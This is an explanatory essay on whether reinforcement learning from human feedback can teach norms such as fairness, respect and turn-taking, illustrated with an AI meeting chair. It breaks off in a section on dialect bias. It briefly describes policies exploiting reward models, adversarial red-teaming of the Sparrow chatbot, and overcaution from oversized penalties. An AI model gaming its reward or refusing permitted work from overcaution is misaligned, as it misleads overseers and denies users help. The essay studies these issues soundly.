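# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback for judgments of fairness, respect and turn-taking

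## What does RLHF learn, and what is a normative judgment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two outputs and choose the better one, a second model learns to score outputs so that the scores predict those choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that score well. The method suits goals that are easier to recognise than to write down. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces it to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose, and credits Christiano and colleagues with popularising its present form in 2017. It then became the main way of turning language models into assistants. Companies still collect such choices. Anthropic's *System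 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers.

RLHF raters often judge whether an answer is useful or correct. Judging whether behavior follows social norms is different. For example, an AI system might chair a meeting of four colleagues, Ruth, Omar, Jonas and Mei, where it decides who speaks, divides tasks among them and corrects them when needed. Even if it understood the agenda very well, it would be a bad chair if it gave one person the dull work, humiliated another and let a third talk over everybody. Whether RLHF could train a good chair depends on what the method learns from a person's choice, and on what kind of judgment fairness, respect and turn-taking require.

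### How the training works

RLHF starts from a language model that can already do the task passably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

The developers then sample two outputs from this model for the same prompt. For the meeting chair, the prompt would be the transcript so far and an output would be the chair's next remark. If Ruth and Mei have just started talking at the same time, output A might be "Mei, go ahead" and output B "Ruth, go ahead."

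A labeller, a person who supplies judgments for training, reads the transcript and picks the better remark. This choice, called a comparison, shows only which remark the labeller preferred, without a reason or a grade. To save time, the InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine outputs at once. The developers then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine outputs yielded 36 comparisons.

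With enough comparisons, developers can fit a reward model, which gives any output a single score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, which adds a small layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into that score. Developers adjust the model until the outputs labellers preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The reward model can then score outputs no labeller saw, which matters because the next step needs far more scores than people could supply by hand.

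That step trains the policy, the AI system whose behaviour the developers want to change. The policy receives a prompt and writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for the labellers, and a policy that chases its score too hard will find outputs that score well and are no good. The InstructGPT developers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

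reward in training = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r(x, y) is its score. π(y | x) is the probability the policy now gives the output, π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a remark 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the remark loses 0.3 points.

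A smaller β makes the policy favor higher-scoring outputs more strongly. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the two remarks began equally likely and A scores one point more than B. With β at 1, the policy says A about 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are e^10 to 1, or roughly 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never says B.

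### The Bradley-Terry formula

The scores get their meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into chances of winning. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point to its origin in matching players in games, and find it unclear why it should carry over to judging text. In its oldest form, each item has a positive strength p, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the total:

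P(A over B) = p(A) / ( p(A) + p(B) )

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models use scores that can also be negative, so the strength becomes e raised to the score. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of A then gives the form that RLHF uses:

P(A over B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) )

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If "Mei, go ahead" scores 2 and "Ruth, go ahead" scores 1, the gap is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the formula gives 1 / 1.37, or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first remark 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

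To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the labels. For one comparison it is

loss = −log P(preferred output over rejected output)

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a labeller who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks B adds 1.31. Training on each label moves the gap between the scores toward the labeller's choice, and moves it more when the model gave that choice a low probability. If 73 out of 100 labellers pick A and 27 pick B, the average loss is lowest when the gap is log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. If all 100 pick A, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Overfitting is also a practical concern, and Lambert reports that most developers train on the comparisons only once.

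Because the formula contains only the gap, adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. Add 10 to each and they become 12 and 11, still one apart, still 73%. Subtract 10 and they become −8 and −9, with the same prediction and the same loss. The algebra is short:

e^(r(x, A) + c) / ( e^(r(x, A) + c) + e^(r(x, B) + c) ) = e^(r(x, A)) / ( e^(r(x, A)) + e^(r(x, B)) )

since every term on the left contains the factor e^c, which cancels. Comparisons therefore fix differences between scores and leave their level open, and a pair of decent remarks can look exactly like a pair of dreadful ones.

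The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function f(x) of the prompt to all the scores changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the drift penalty. The policy stays the same because, in the rule given above, every output for the prompt is multiplied by the same factor e^(f(x)/β), which the rescaling removes.

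According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a single convention, such as making the scores sum to zero, fixes every score in the model if a chain of comparisons links each item to every other. Chess players are linked in this way because they keep meeting new opponents. In standard RLHF, the two outputs being compared answer the same prompt, so no chain links Monday's meeting to Tuesday's. A reward model still produces scores for both days because it uses the same weights for all prompts, but the labels provide no test of whether a 2 on Monday is better than a 1 on Tuesday. The InstructGPT developers shifted all scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. This convention is sensible, but it sets only one constant, while the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook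 on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility and recommends testing a reward model on held-out comparisons.

The formula is also an assumption about people, which may be false. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that it holds exactly when each output can be given a strength such that the odds between any two outputs are the ratio of their strengths. For example, if labellers prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. If they prefer C to A instead, no set of scores fits. Fitting still returns the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the real choices on average, with the most weight on the pairs that labellers saw most often.

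*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the formula is exactly right. A system recommends recipes for dinner. Each recipe has a base score that is the same for everybody, each person adds a random private bonus to each recipe, and everyone picks the recipe with the highest total. If the bonuses follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices obey the formula. This seems a fair description of choosing dinner, because the 27% who pick the other dish have their own tastes and nobody has made a mistake. It fits the meeting less well, because someone who thinks Ruth should speak before Mei probably either misread the transcript or holds a different view of what a chair owes the people in the room, and the formula represents both as a random private bonus.

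### Norms and normative judgments

A view of what a chair owes people is a normative judgment, which concerns what ought to be done or is permitted rather than what is the case or what one likes. *Defining Normativity* (Finlay, 2019) warns that it is hard to find a definition every philosopher in the field accepts. Philosophers do agree on central cases, such as the words "ought" and "wrong" and judgments about reasons to act, and many of them contrast "normative" with "descriptive". They disagree about what makes such a judgment normative. Some hold that it represents a special kind of fact, and others that it has a function other than representing, such as expressing an attitude or putting pressure on choice. Without settling that dispute, we can still ask whether a reward model can predict these judgments, though the dispute would matter to anyone who wanted to call the predictions true.

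Four remarks about the meeting illustrate the differences. "Ruth has spoken for eleven of the last twenty minutes" is a factual description that anyone with a stopwatch can check. "I enjoy listening to Mei more" expresses a taste. "Ruth usually goes first in this team" describes what people do. "Mei should have the floor now" is normative, and it does not follow from the other three, even together, without a further principle about who deserves the floor.

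Lambert illustrates the difference between taste and fact with two requests to a chatbot, one for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and one for the name of the president of the United States. A reader comparing two goldfish poems has little to go on except which one they like, whereas the question about the president has a right answer. Normative questions resemble both. People give reasons for their answers and expect others to accept them, as they do with factual questions, but they can't look the answers up, just as they can't look up which poem is better.

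A norm, by contrast, belongs to a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. These rules are typically visible in regular behaviour maintained by social pressure, which can be as mild as a correction or a disapproving look. Bicchieri, however, holds in *The Grammar of Society* that some social norms go unenforced. On her account, a norm persists because enough people believe that the rule exists and applies, expect others to follow it, and prefer to follow it themselves as long as they have that expectation.

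A norm is "not a statistical average of actual behavior", as Robin M. Williams Jr. writes in *Norms*, so it can only sometimes be inferred from what people do. Bicchieri gives several examples of the difference. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did, so the habit is not a norm in her sense. Conversely, a country may have laws against bribery and many citizens who personally condemn it, while bribes remain common and tolerated. Prohibitions are even harder to infer, because an effective one leaves no violations to observe. If nobody in a hundred meeting transcripts mocks a colleague's accent, the transcripts alone do not show whether the group forbids it or the idea never came up.

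Norms and normative judgments can also conflict. Suppose everyone in the team expects Ruth, who heads the department, to speak first, and frowns at anyone who does not wait for her. That is a norm, and reporting it is description. Mei may still judge that the team ought to drop it. A developer who wants to "teach the chair norms" could mean that the chair should follow whatever the group upholds, or that it should do what is right, and in this team the chair's remarks would differ depending on which the developer meant. The labeller only marks a winner, so a comparison has the same form in both cases, as it does when the labeller compares goldfish poems.

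### Three decisions for the chair

Norms range from what *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* calls prototypical moral matters of harm and fairness to rules about queuing at the grocery store. The chair encounters some of this range within an hour.

Its fairness problem is who should do the year's expenses. Four jobs are left to hand out. Three take an hour each, but the expenses take a whole day and nobody wants them. The chair could give them to Jonas, who is quickest at them, or to Omar, who has the emptiest calendar, or split them equally among all four people. What is fair depends on people's claims and needs. Jonas did the expenses for the last two years, which gives him a claim to be spared. Mei has to leave at three to collect a child. Omar may have agreed last month to take the next tedious job, and the case for choosing him is weaker if he did not. What is fair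 also depends on which principle of division the group accepts. Bicchieri remarks that she would not even try to ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Pay by education and pay by seniority are both recognisable standards of fairness, but different people earn more under each.

The problem of respect arises when Omar, in his first month, quotes last year's budget as this year's. The chair has to correct him because the others are about to plan around the wrong figure. It could say "That was last year's figure; this year we have 12,000." It could also say "Omar, that's wrong. Please check before you speak." Both remarks correct the error, so judging them on accuracy would barely separate them. Whether they are respectful depends on the wording and on who is being corrected. Ruth might not mind the blunt version. In some workplaces,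 though, correcting the head of department in public would be a more serious offence, and the chair would do better to send her a private note. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cultural variation and rules that apply only to certain people, such as leaders, as ordinary features of norms.

When Ruth and Mei start speaking at the same time, "Mei, go ahead" and "Ruth, go ahead" are equally short and polite, and nobody could tell from the words alone which is better. This turn-taking decision depends on who has spoken so far. Ruth has had eleven of the last twenty minutes, while Mei has tried to come in twice and Jonas has cut her off both times, so Mei should get the floor. If the two names were swapped throughout that history, Ruth should get it, although the two candidate remarks would be the same. In the formula's notation, everything that decides the matter is in the transcript,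 x, rather than in the remark, y, so a labeller who sees only the last few lines would be guessing.

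## How could a reward model be used to teach norms?

The case for using reward models to teach norms rests on the claim that the method doesn't depend on a particular ethical view. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, called the approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supply enough feedback. If they are right, a team that shares out work by seniority and one that shares it equally could train their AI chairs with the same software, changing only the labels.

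Their proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from examples, much as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs without anybody defining a cat. It also assumes that, for many tasks, people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it. Both assumptions seem reasonable for the meeting chair. Few people could define a humiliating correction, but most would recognise one, including people who would struggle to word a tactful correction.

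Leike and colleagues also gave a short proof that a suitable reward exists. A history is a complete record of what the system observed and did, and H is the set of all histories in which it behaved acceptably. If H contains at least one history, define a reward that is positive every few steps as long as the history so far belongs to H, and zero otherwise. A policy that maximizes this reward will produce only histories in H. So if there is any acceptable way to chair the meeting, some reward function would teach it.

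The proof is sound but shows little, because whoever wrote this reward would already need to know how to sort every possible meeting into acceptable and unacceptable. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open whether a reward model could learn such a function from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases. They also set aside whose preferences to use and how to combine them, and considered one system serving one user, whereas the chair serves four people. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, quote the neutrality claim and respond that the organisation building an application has to specify its ethics and answer for whose preferences count. Even if the method is neutral, its users can't be, because they choose the labellers and the question the labellers answer.

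### One verdict or several

Suppose the chair has to correct Omar's budget figure and assign the expenses in a single response. Response A corrects him politely and assigns the expenses to Jonas for the third year in a row. Response B says "Omar, that's wrong. Please check before you speak," and splits the expenses equally among all four.

In the simplest design, the labeller makes one overall comparison. A labeller might pick B because a third year of expenses seems worse than a curt sentence. Training then raises B's score relative to A's, which rewards the curt sentence along with the fairer division. Other comparisons can correct this if they include polite responses with fair divisions and curt ones with unfair divisions. But if curtness and fairness nearly always occur together in the data, the reward model cannot separate them. The advantage of this design is that the labeller can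 take everything into account, including faults that nobody thought to list.

The alternative is to ask about each rule separately. Did the chair humiliate anyone? Did it divide the work fairly? For A the answers are no and no, and for B they are yes and yes. Each answer is an acceptability label, a yes-or-no judgment of one output on its own, without a rival. A reward model trained on such labels can penalise B's curt sentence and still reward its division of the work. In exchange, labellers have to answer more questions per response, and someone has to write the rules. A fault that no rule mentions goes unpenalised, and the word "fairly" still conceals the dispute between seniority and equal shares. (Developers can also have an AI judge apply the written rules, or settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote.)

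Some rules are definite enough to need no labels. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, wrote norms in a formal notation, for example that a buyer must pay with cash. Their system checked whether an agent's behaviour fulfilled each norm, violated it or did neither, and turned the result into a reward. "Mei speaks before Ruth" would fit this notation, but "Correct Omar respectfully" would fit only if somebody could first list every behaviour that counts as respectful.

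### Sparrow

DeepMind tried labelling rule by rule in 2022 with Sparrow, a research chatbot that answered questions and could search the internet for evidence. Sparrow is old for the field, but it remains a useful example because its developers kept the rules separate from general usefulness. They wrote 23 rules in ordinary language, drawing on existing research on harmful language and consulting experts. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) gives some of them: the chatbot should not make threats, make hateful or insulting comments, or pretend to have a human identity.

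They then collected separate data for usefulness and for the rules. For usefulness, participants chose the answer they liked most from several answers to the same question, and DeepMind trained an ordinary preference model on these choices. For the rules, participants talked to the chatbot and tried to trick it into breaking them. This adversarial probing helps because a fairly polite chatbot rarely insults anyone in normal conversation, and a model can't learn to detect insults from hardly any examples. To probe the meeting chair, a tester could play Omar and misquote the budget five times in a row.

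DeepMind trained a second model on these conversations to detect violations. This rule-conditional model took the text of a rule and a conversation as input and estimated whether the chatbot had broken that rule. One model could therefore cover all 23 rules, and labels about insults could improve its judgments about threats. DeepMind used both models in the reinforcement learning, rewarding Sparrow for answers people liked and for following the rules.

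Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time after it was trained, compared with about a quarter of the time for the original dialogue model. The 8% figure probably overstates how often Sparrow would offend someone who wasn't trying to trick it.

Sparrow still sometimes gave made-up facts or off-topic answers. DeepMind called the rules preliminary, wanted affected groups to help write better ones, and had worked only in English. Most of the example rules it gives are prohibitions, and a chair could obey all of them while ignoring Mei.

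For fairness, a more serious problem was that Sparrow could follow its rules and still show distributional biases, which appear only across many answers. A chair could be biased in the same way. Giving Jonas the expenses may be defensible in any one meeting, so a labeller who sees one meeting at a time may approve it every time, and Jonas ends up doing the expenses every year.

### MORAL

Sparrow's developers had to put each norm into words. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, instead took norms from demonstrations and used comparisons only to decide how much weight each should have. Their method starts with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. This gives one reward function per demonstrator, and the method adds them up:

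total reward = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + …

The method starts by treating every set of weights as equally plausible. It trains a policy on the average weights, shows an expert two samples of the policy's behaviour, and uses the expert's choice to update the weights through the Bradley-Terry formula. It repeats this cycle, each time looking for a pair of samples for which the expert's choice would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. The comparisons are needed to determine only a few numbers, because the demonstrations have already supplied the rest.

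Peschl and colleagues tested this in two small simulated worlds. In the first, called Emergency, an agent has 75 steps on a six-by-six grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. A hand-written reward gave the agent points for every step at the extinguisher and none for helping people. The norm of helping came from 50 demonstrations by a program trained to save as many people as possible. A simulated expert then compared 25 pairs of runs, always preferring the run that saved more people and considering the fire only when both saved the same number.

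The resulting agent saved 5.76 of the six people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. Standard preference learning, in which a single reward model learns everything from comparisons, saved almost as many people (5.62) but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher, even with 1,000 comparisons. Peschl and colleagues suggest that the single model can lose what it learned about the fire while it learns to save more people. However, the test favored MORAL, which also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward.

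In the second world, Delivery, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and it broke any vase it stepped on. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. With 25 comparisons per run, the method found policies that mostly matched the simulated expert's preferred balance of delivering, helping and cleaning. Some of these policies also avoided the vases, although nobody had given feedback about vases. When Peschl and colleagues answered all 25 comparisons in favour of breaking more vases, the agent still broke fewer as training went on. Both demonstrators' rewards discouraged breakage, so no mixture of the two could encourage it.

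That protection holds only if every reward in the mixture accounts for the norm. The vase-breaking test left out the delivery reward, which did not account for vases. When Peschl and colleagues included it, policies that put more weight on delivering packages broke more vases.

These experiments all used simulated experts, and people are less consistent. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the policies matched the intended balance much less closely. The approach would still suit the meeting chair in some ways. Recordings of good chairs could supply the demonstrations, and a few comparisons could set the balance between courtesy and speed. As with the vases, courtesy could suffer if speed gets a large weight.

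### When a norm becomes a price

If a reward adds the value of completing a task to a penalty for breaking a norm, it puts a price on the norm, and training favours paying that price whenever the task is worth more. Suppose the chair could finish the meeting on time by cutting Mei off in mid-sentence. Finishing on time is worth 3 points and the interruption costs 2:

let Mei finish: 0

cut Mei off: 3 − 2 = 1

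Interrupting Mei scores one point higher than not interrupting her, the same gap as between the two remarks in the earlier example. With a weak drift penalty, the trained policy would therefore almost always interrupt her. This could happen even if the reward model had learned that interrupting is bad.

Norms should sometimes give way. If the fire alarm goes off, the chair should interrupt Mei. The problem with the sum is that any large enough gain can outweigh the norm, whatever kind of gain it is, so enough saved minutes would justify humiliating Omar. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, trace the difficulty to the nature of reward. Rewards come in degrees, whereas an action is simply right or wrong. A single reward function can also represent only one kind of reason, while morality involves many, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. An action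 can still count as "right" if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward, but in the example above that would make it right to cut Mei off. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore want a moral reward function separate from the one for the agent's other goals.

The objection does not apply to the existence proof by Leike and colleagues. Their agent receives reward only while its whole history is acceptable, so if it commits a violation, it forfeits the reward and cannot make up for it by saving time. A single number can therefore enforce a prohibition, at least where some policy is certain to comply. The problem comes from adding up separate gains and penalties, as practical systems tend to do.

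The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. With a penalty of 5 points, cutting Mei off scores −2. If the two actions began equally likely, the policy cuts her off 12% of the time with β at 1 and practically never with β at 0.1. But a task gain of 6 would outweigh this penalty. If gains have a known limit, developers can set the penalty above it. In Emergency, the agent can spend at most 75 steps at the extinguisher, so developers could make each person worth more than all 75. They can't rely on such a limit with a learned reward, which may give absurdly high scores to strange outputs. Leike and colleagues warn that larger rewards later can compensate for a large negative reward.

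Very large penalties also make a system overcautious. Suppose the penalty is 100 points and the chair's remark has a 5% chance of counting as a rude interruption. The expected penalty is 5 points, which is more than the 3 points for finishing on time, so the chair would let Ruth talk for the whole hour. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, adds that a penalty sets how much reward offsets a violation, but not how many violations will remain. Developers have to find a suitable value by trial and error, and that value may fail on the next task. When there are several rules, they have to choose all the penalties together.

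Developers can instead state a limit on violations directly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it calls cost. Training looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays below a limit d. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model learns from comparisons and also from labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe. The second kind of label matters because it fixes where zero lies, which comparisons alone leave open. To enforce the limit, training maximises the average of

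reward − λ · (cost − d)

and adjusts λ as it goes, raising it when the average cost is too high. This brings back the price, with the advantage that developers choose the level of harm and the algorithm finds the price that achieves it. They pay for this in computing, since the method has to train three models, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes as expensive in memory and compute.

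A greater worry for norms is that the limit applies to the average cost. Say a polite correction has a cost of −1, a humiliating one has a cost of 9, and the limit is 0. A chair that makes nine polite corrections and one humiliating one has an average cost of 0, so it passes. Some newer methods go beyond the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions one designed to give a high-confidence guarantee of safety and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both still depend on a cost model that can recognise humiliation.

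A stricter option, which Leike and colleagues also discuss, is to train a model that blocks unacceptable actions. The system then can't commit a violation that the blocker recognises, however high the reward. But people have to work out beforehand which actions could lead to unacceptable outcomes, and a blocker that stops every interruption will also stop the system from interrupting to tell people about a fire alarm.

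Separate reward models let a designer rank norms above tasks without setting an exchange rate between them. The chair would compare two remarks on respect first and consider speed only if they tied, as MORAL's simulated expert did with people and fire. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such rankings in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The usual theory behind rewards assumes continuity, which implies that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is acceptable for a good enough chance of the best one. Someone who would accept no risk of humiliating Omar, however much time it saved, violates this assumption. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition under which no single reward can represent such preferences and training needs two, in order of priority.

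Taken literally, that attitude would stop the chair from ever correcting Omar, because every correction carries some risk of humiliating someone. Learned scores also almost never tie exactly, so a respect score of 1.01 would beat 1.00 and speed would almost never count. Developers could treat small differences as ties, but then they would have to decide how much disrespect is small enough to ignore. Knoks and Slavkovik raise another objection to fixed rankings. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than a person's welfare.

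Overall comparisons handle such changes of priority better. A reward model that reads the whole transcript can learn to score an interruption high during a fire alarm and low during Mei's report, without a written penalty. If labellers reject humiliating remarks however much time they save, the model can learn that too. But labellers need to compare cases where kindness and saving time conflict, such as a remark that humiliates Omar but saves half an hour and a kind one that saves no time. If every humiliating remark in the data is also useless, the reward model has no evidence about that choice, and reinforcement learning may well find remarks that are both humiliating and useful.

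## Do comparisons teach fairness and respect?

People who compare two ways of dividing work sometimes have to do the work themselves. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that relies on people with a similar stake in what they compare. Groups of four played an investment game for real money under two different rules for sharing the proceeds, and each player then voted for one of the rules. The voters were comparing rules they had played under for ten rounds, whereas an ordinary labeller compares two pieces of text that often concern other people.

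### The game and the votes

In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then determines how much each player gets back. One player, the head, receives 10 coins a round. The other three, the tails, all receive the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. The head is chosen at random, so nobody has earned the larger endowment.

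Koster and colleagues began with three rules that correspond to familiar political positions. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives all players 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins that they put in, so a tail who gives 2 out of 2 earns a larger share than a head who gives 4 out of 10. If the players contribute exactly these amounts, the fund of 10 coins grows to 16, and the rules divide it as follows:

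| Rule | Head gets back | Each tail gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Libertarian | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Each rule had a drawback when people played under it. Under equal shares, a player got back only 0.4 coins for each coin put in, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule raised contributions but left the players very unequal. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tails quickly learned to contribute, but the head's contributions stayed flat, which left less to share.

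To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks on records of real games to imitate how people played and voted. They used these simulated players because training with live groups would have cost too much and taken too long. Next, they used reinforcement learning to adjust a redistribution rule so that it won as many simulated votes as possible. New groups of people then played under the trained rule and a rival rule, and voted between them. Koster and colleagues used these games to improve the simulated players, then repeated the process. The simulated voters served roughly the same purpose as a reward model in RLHF.

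The trained rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It therefore reduced the initial inequality and punished free riders. It won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 64.5% when all four players received 10 coins, but 47.4%, statistically a draw, in the most unequal groups, where the tail players received only 2 or 4.

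Koster and colleagues also compared the trained rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to do the job and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Even so, 63.3% of the new players preferred the trained rule.

### Is the popular rule the fair one?

There is a good case for treating these votes as evidence of fairness. People disagree about what a just division is, so a developer who writes a standard into the reward imposes one side's answer on everybody. Koster and colleagues argue that a vote takes that choice away from researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative. The voters also knew both rules from having earned or lost money under them, and ten rounds can reveal a pattern that a single decision hides, such as Jonas getting the expenses every year. If people with that experience still accept a rule, an outsider can't easily insist that it wrongs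 them.

But people may accept a rule simply because it benefits them. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Mei vote that Jonas should always do the expenses. Their rule wins 75% of the votes, a larger share than Koster and colleagues' rule won against any of its three rivals. The rule is both popular and unfair because it saves three people a day's work by making the fourth do it. Jonas has a reason to object that the others ought to answer, but the count includes it only as one vote out of four.

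Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, the "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, and they suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities. This seems sensible, but it means the vote alone is not enough, because the protection would have to come from some other idea of fairness.

In one experiment, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid mainly the tails, who cast three of the four votes, and neglected the head. Yet 57.2% of real players preferred the original rule, perhaps because they disliked seeing the head exploited. Self-interest would explain the votes just as well, because under the second rule the head quickly stopped contributing, which left everyone worse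 off, including the tails. The result therefore doesn't establish that voters look after the minority. The head was safe because the others needed its coins, and Jonas lacks the same protection because he can't so easily stop doing his job.

After voting, the players answered separate questions about which referee would be fairer and which would leave them individually better off. A developer who wants to train for fairness should keep those questions separate. A vote is better evidence of fairness when the voters don't know which position they will occupy, the idea behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". If the four colleagues had to choose a rule before drawing lots for the expenses, each would have a reason to care about the loser. The players in the game, however, already knew who was the head when they voted.

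### How reward models judge norms and stereotypes

Most reward models learn from labellers who have much less at stake and who often choose the more helpful answer over the fairer one. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested what 27 such models had learned about safety, morality, ethical reasoning and social bias, and studied five strong ones in detail.

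Datasets on these subjects seldom come as comparisons, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez converted them. An item in the dataset Moral Stories, for instance, describes a situation, a person's intention and two ways of acting on it, one of which breaks a norm. Ghazaryan and Dönmez removed the sentence stating the norm, paired the two actions and checked whether each of the five reward models scored the acceptable one higher. The models did so in 88% to 95% of pairs. In a safety dataset, they scored the safe reply above the unsafe one in 84% to 92% of pairs. On questions of justice, which paired a reasonable claim with an unreasonable one about the same scenario, they scored the reasonable claim higher 83.5% to 90.5% of the time.

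Ghazaryan and Dönmez's results on everyday morality and utilitarian judgments looked much worse, often close to chance, largely because of how they ran the test. They asked the same neutral question every time and scored the described act as if it were a reply. In a check with properly matched everyday cases, one model was right 39% of the time with that question and 99.6% of the time when the prompt made clear what was wanted. A reward model scores how well a reply suits a prompt, so it can detect a bad act and still give its description a high score.

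These models would probably recognise a humiliating correction. But a test with an answer key needs cases where one option is clearly better, and the dispute about who should do the expenses is hard because several answers are reasonable. The high scores on justice are therefore weak evidence of how a reward model would rank those answers.

For bias, there was often no correct answer, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked whether models consistently preferred one kind of answer. The dataset StereoSet offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of the same context. The model Skywork-8B scored the anti-stereotype higher in 36% of pairs about gender and 42% about occupation, but in 57% about race and 60% about religion (the last from only 78 pairs). These opposite preferences cancelled out, giving an almost even overall figure of about 49%. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly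 favoured gender stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the reverse.

If this tilt carries over to meetings, a reward model might score "Mei, could you take the minutes?" slightly above "Jonas, could you take the minutes?" when both are equally free. Training could reinforce this pattern without any labeller approving of it or even noticing it.

A developer could easily miss such a bias. ArmoRM-8B scored otherwise identical sentences with male and female pronouns almost equally, yet it showed the strongest bias of the five models towards gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Across 24 models, higher scores on RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, correlated with better answers on safety, morality and ethics, but not reliably with gender bias. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting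 them to reflect a particular group's views was not enough to overcome this.

A model that avoids stereotypes can favor irrelevant text instead. One of the five models, InternLM2-7B, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. This effect also depended on the wording of the prompt, and an explicit instruction to continue the text largely removed it.

### Dialect

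A reward model may also treat people differently because of how they speak. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated the prompts and replies in 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used rules that its speakers had helped to validate. The translation should preserve the meaning, so the better reply should still be better.

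All 17 reward models tested became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, the prompt was a request for the PIN to a partner's phone. The reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but after translation it scored the reply that gave the PIN higher.

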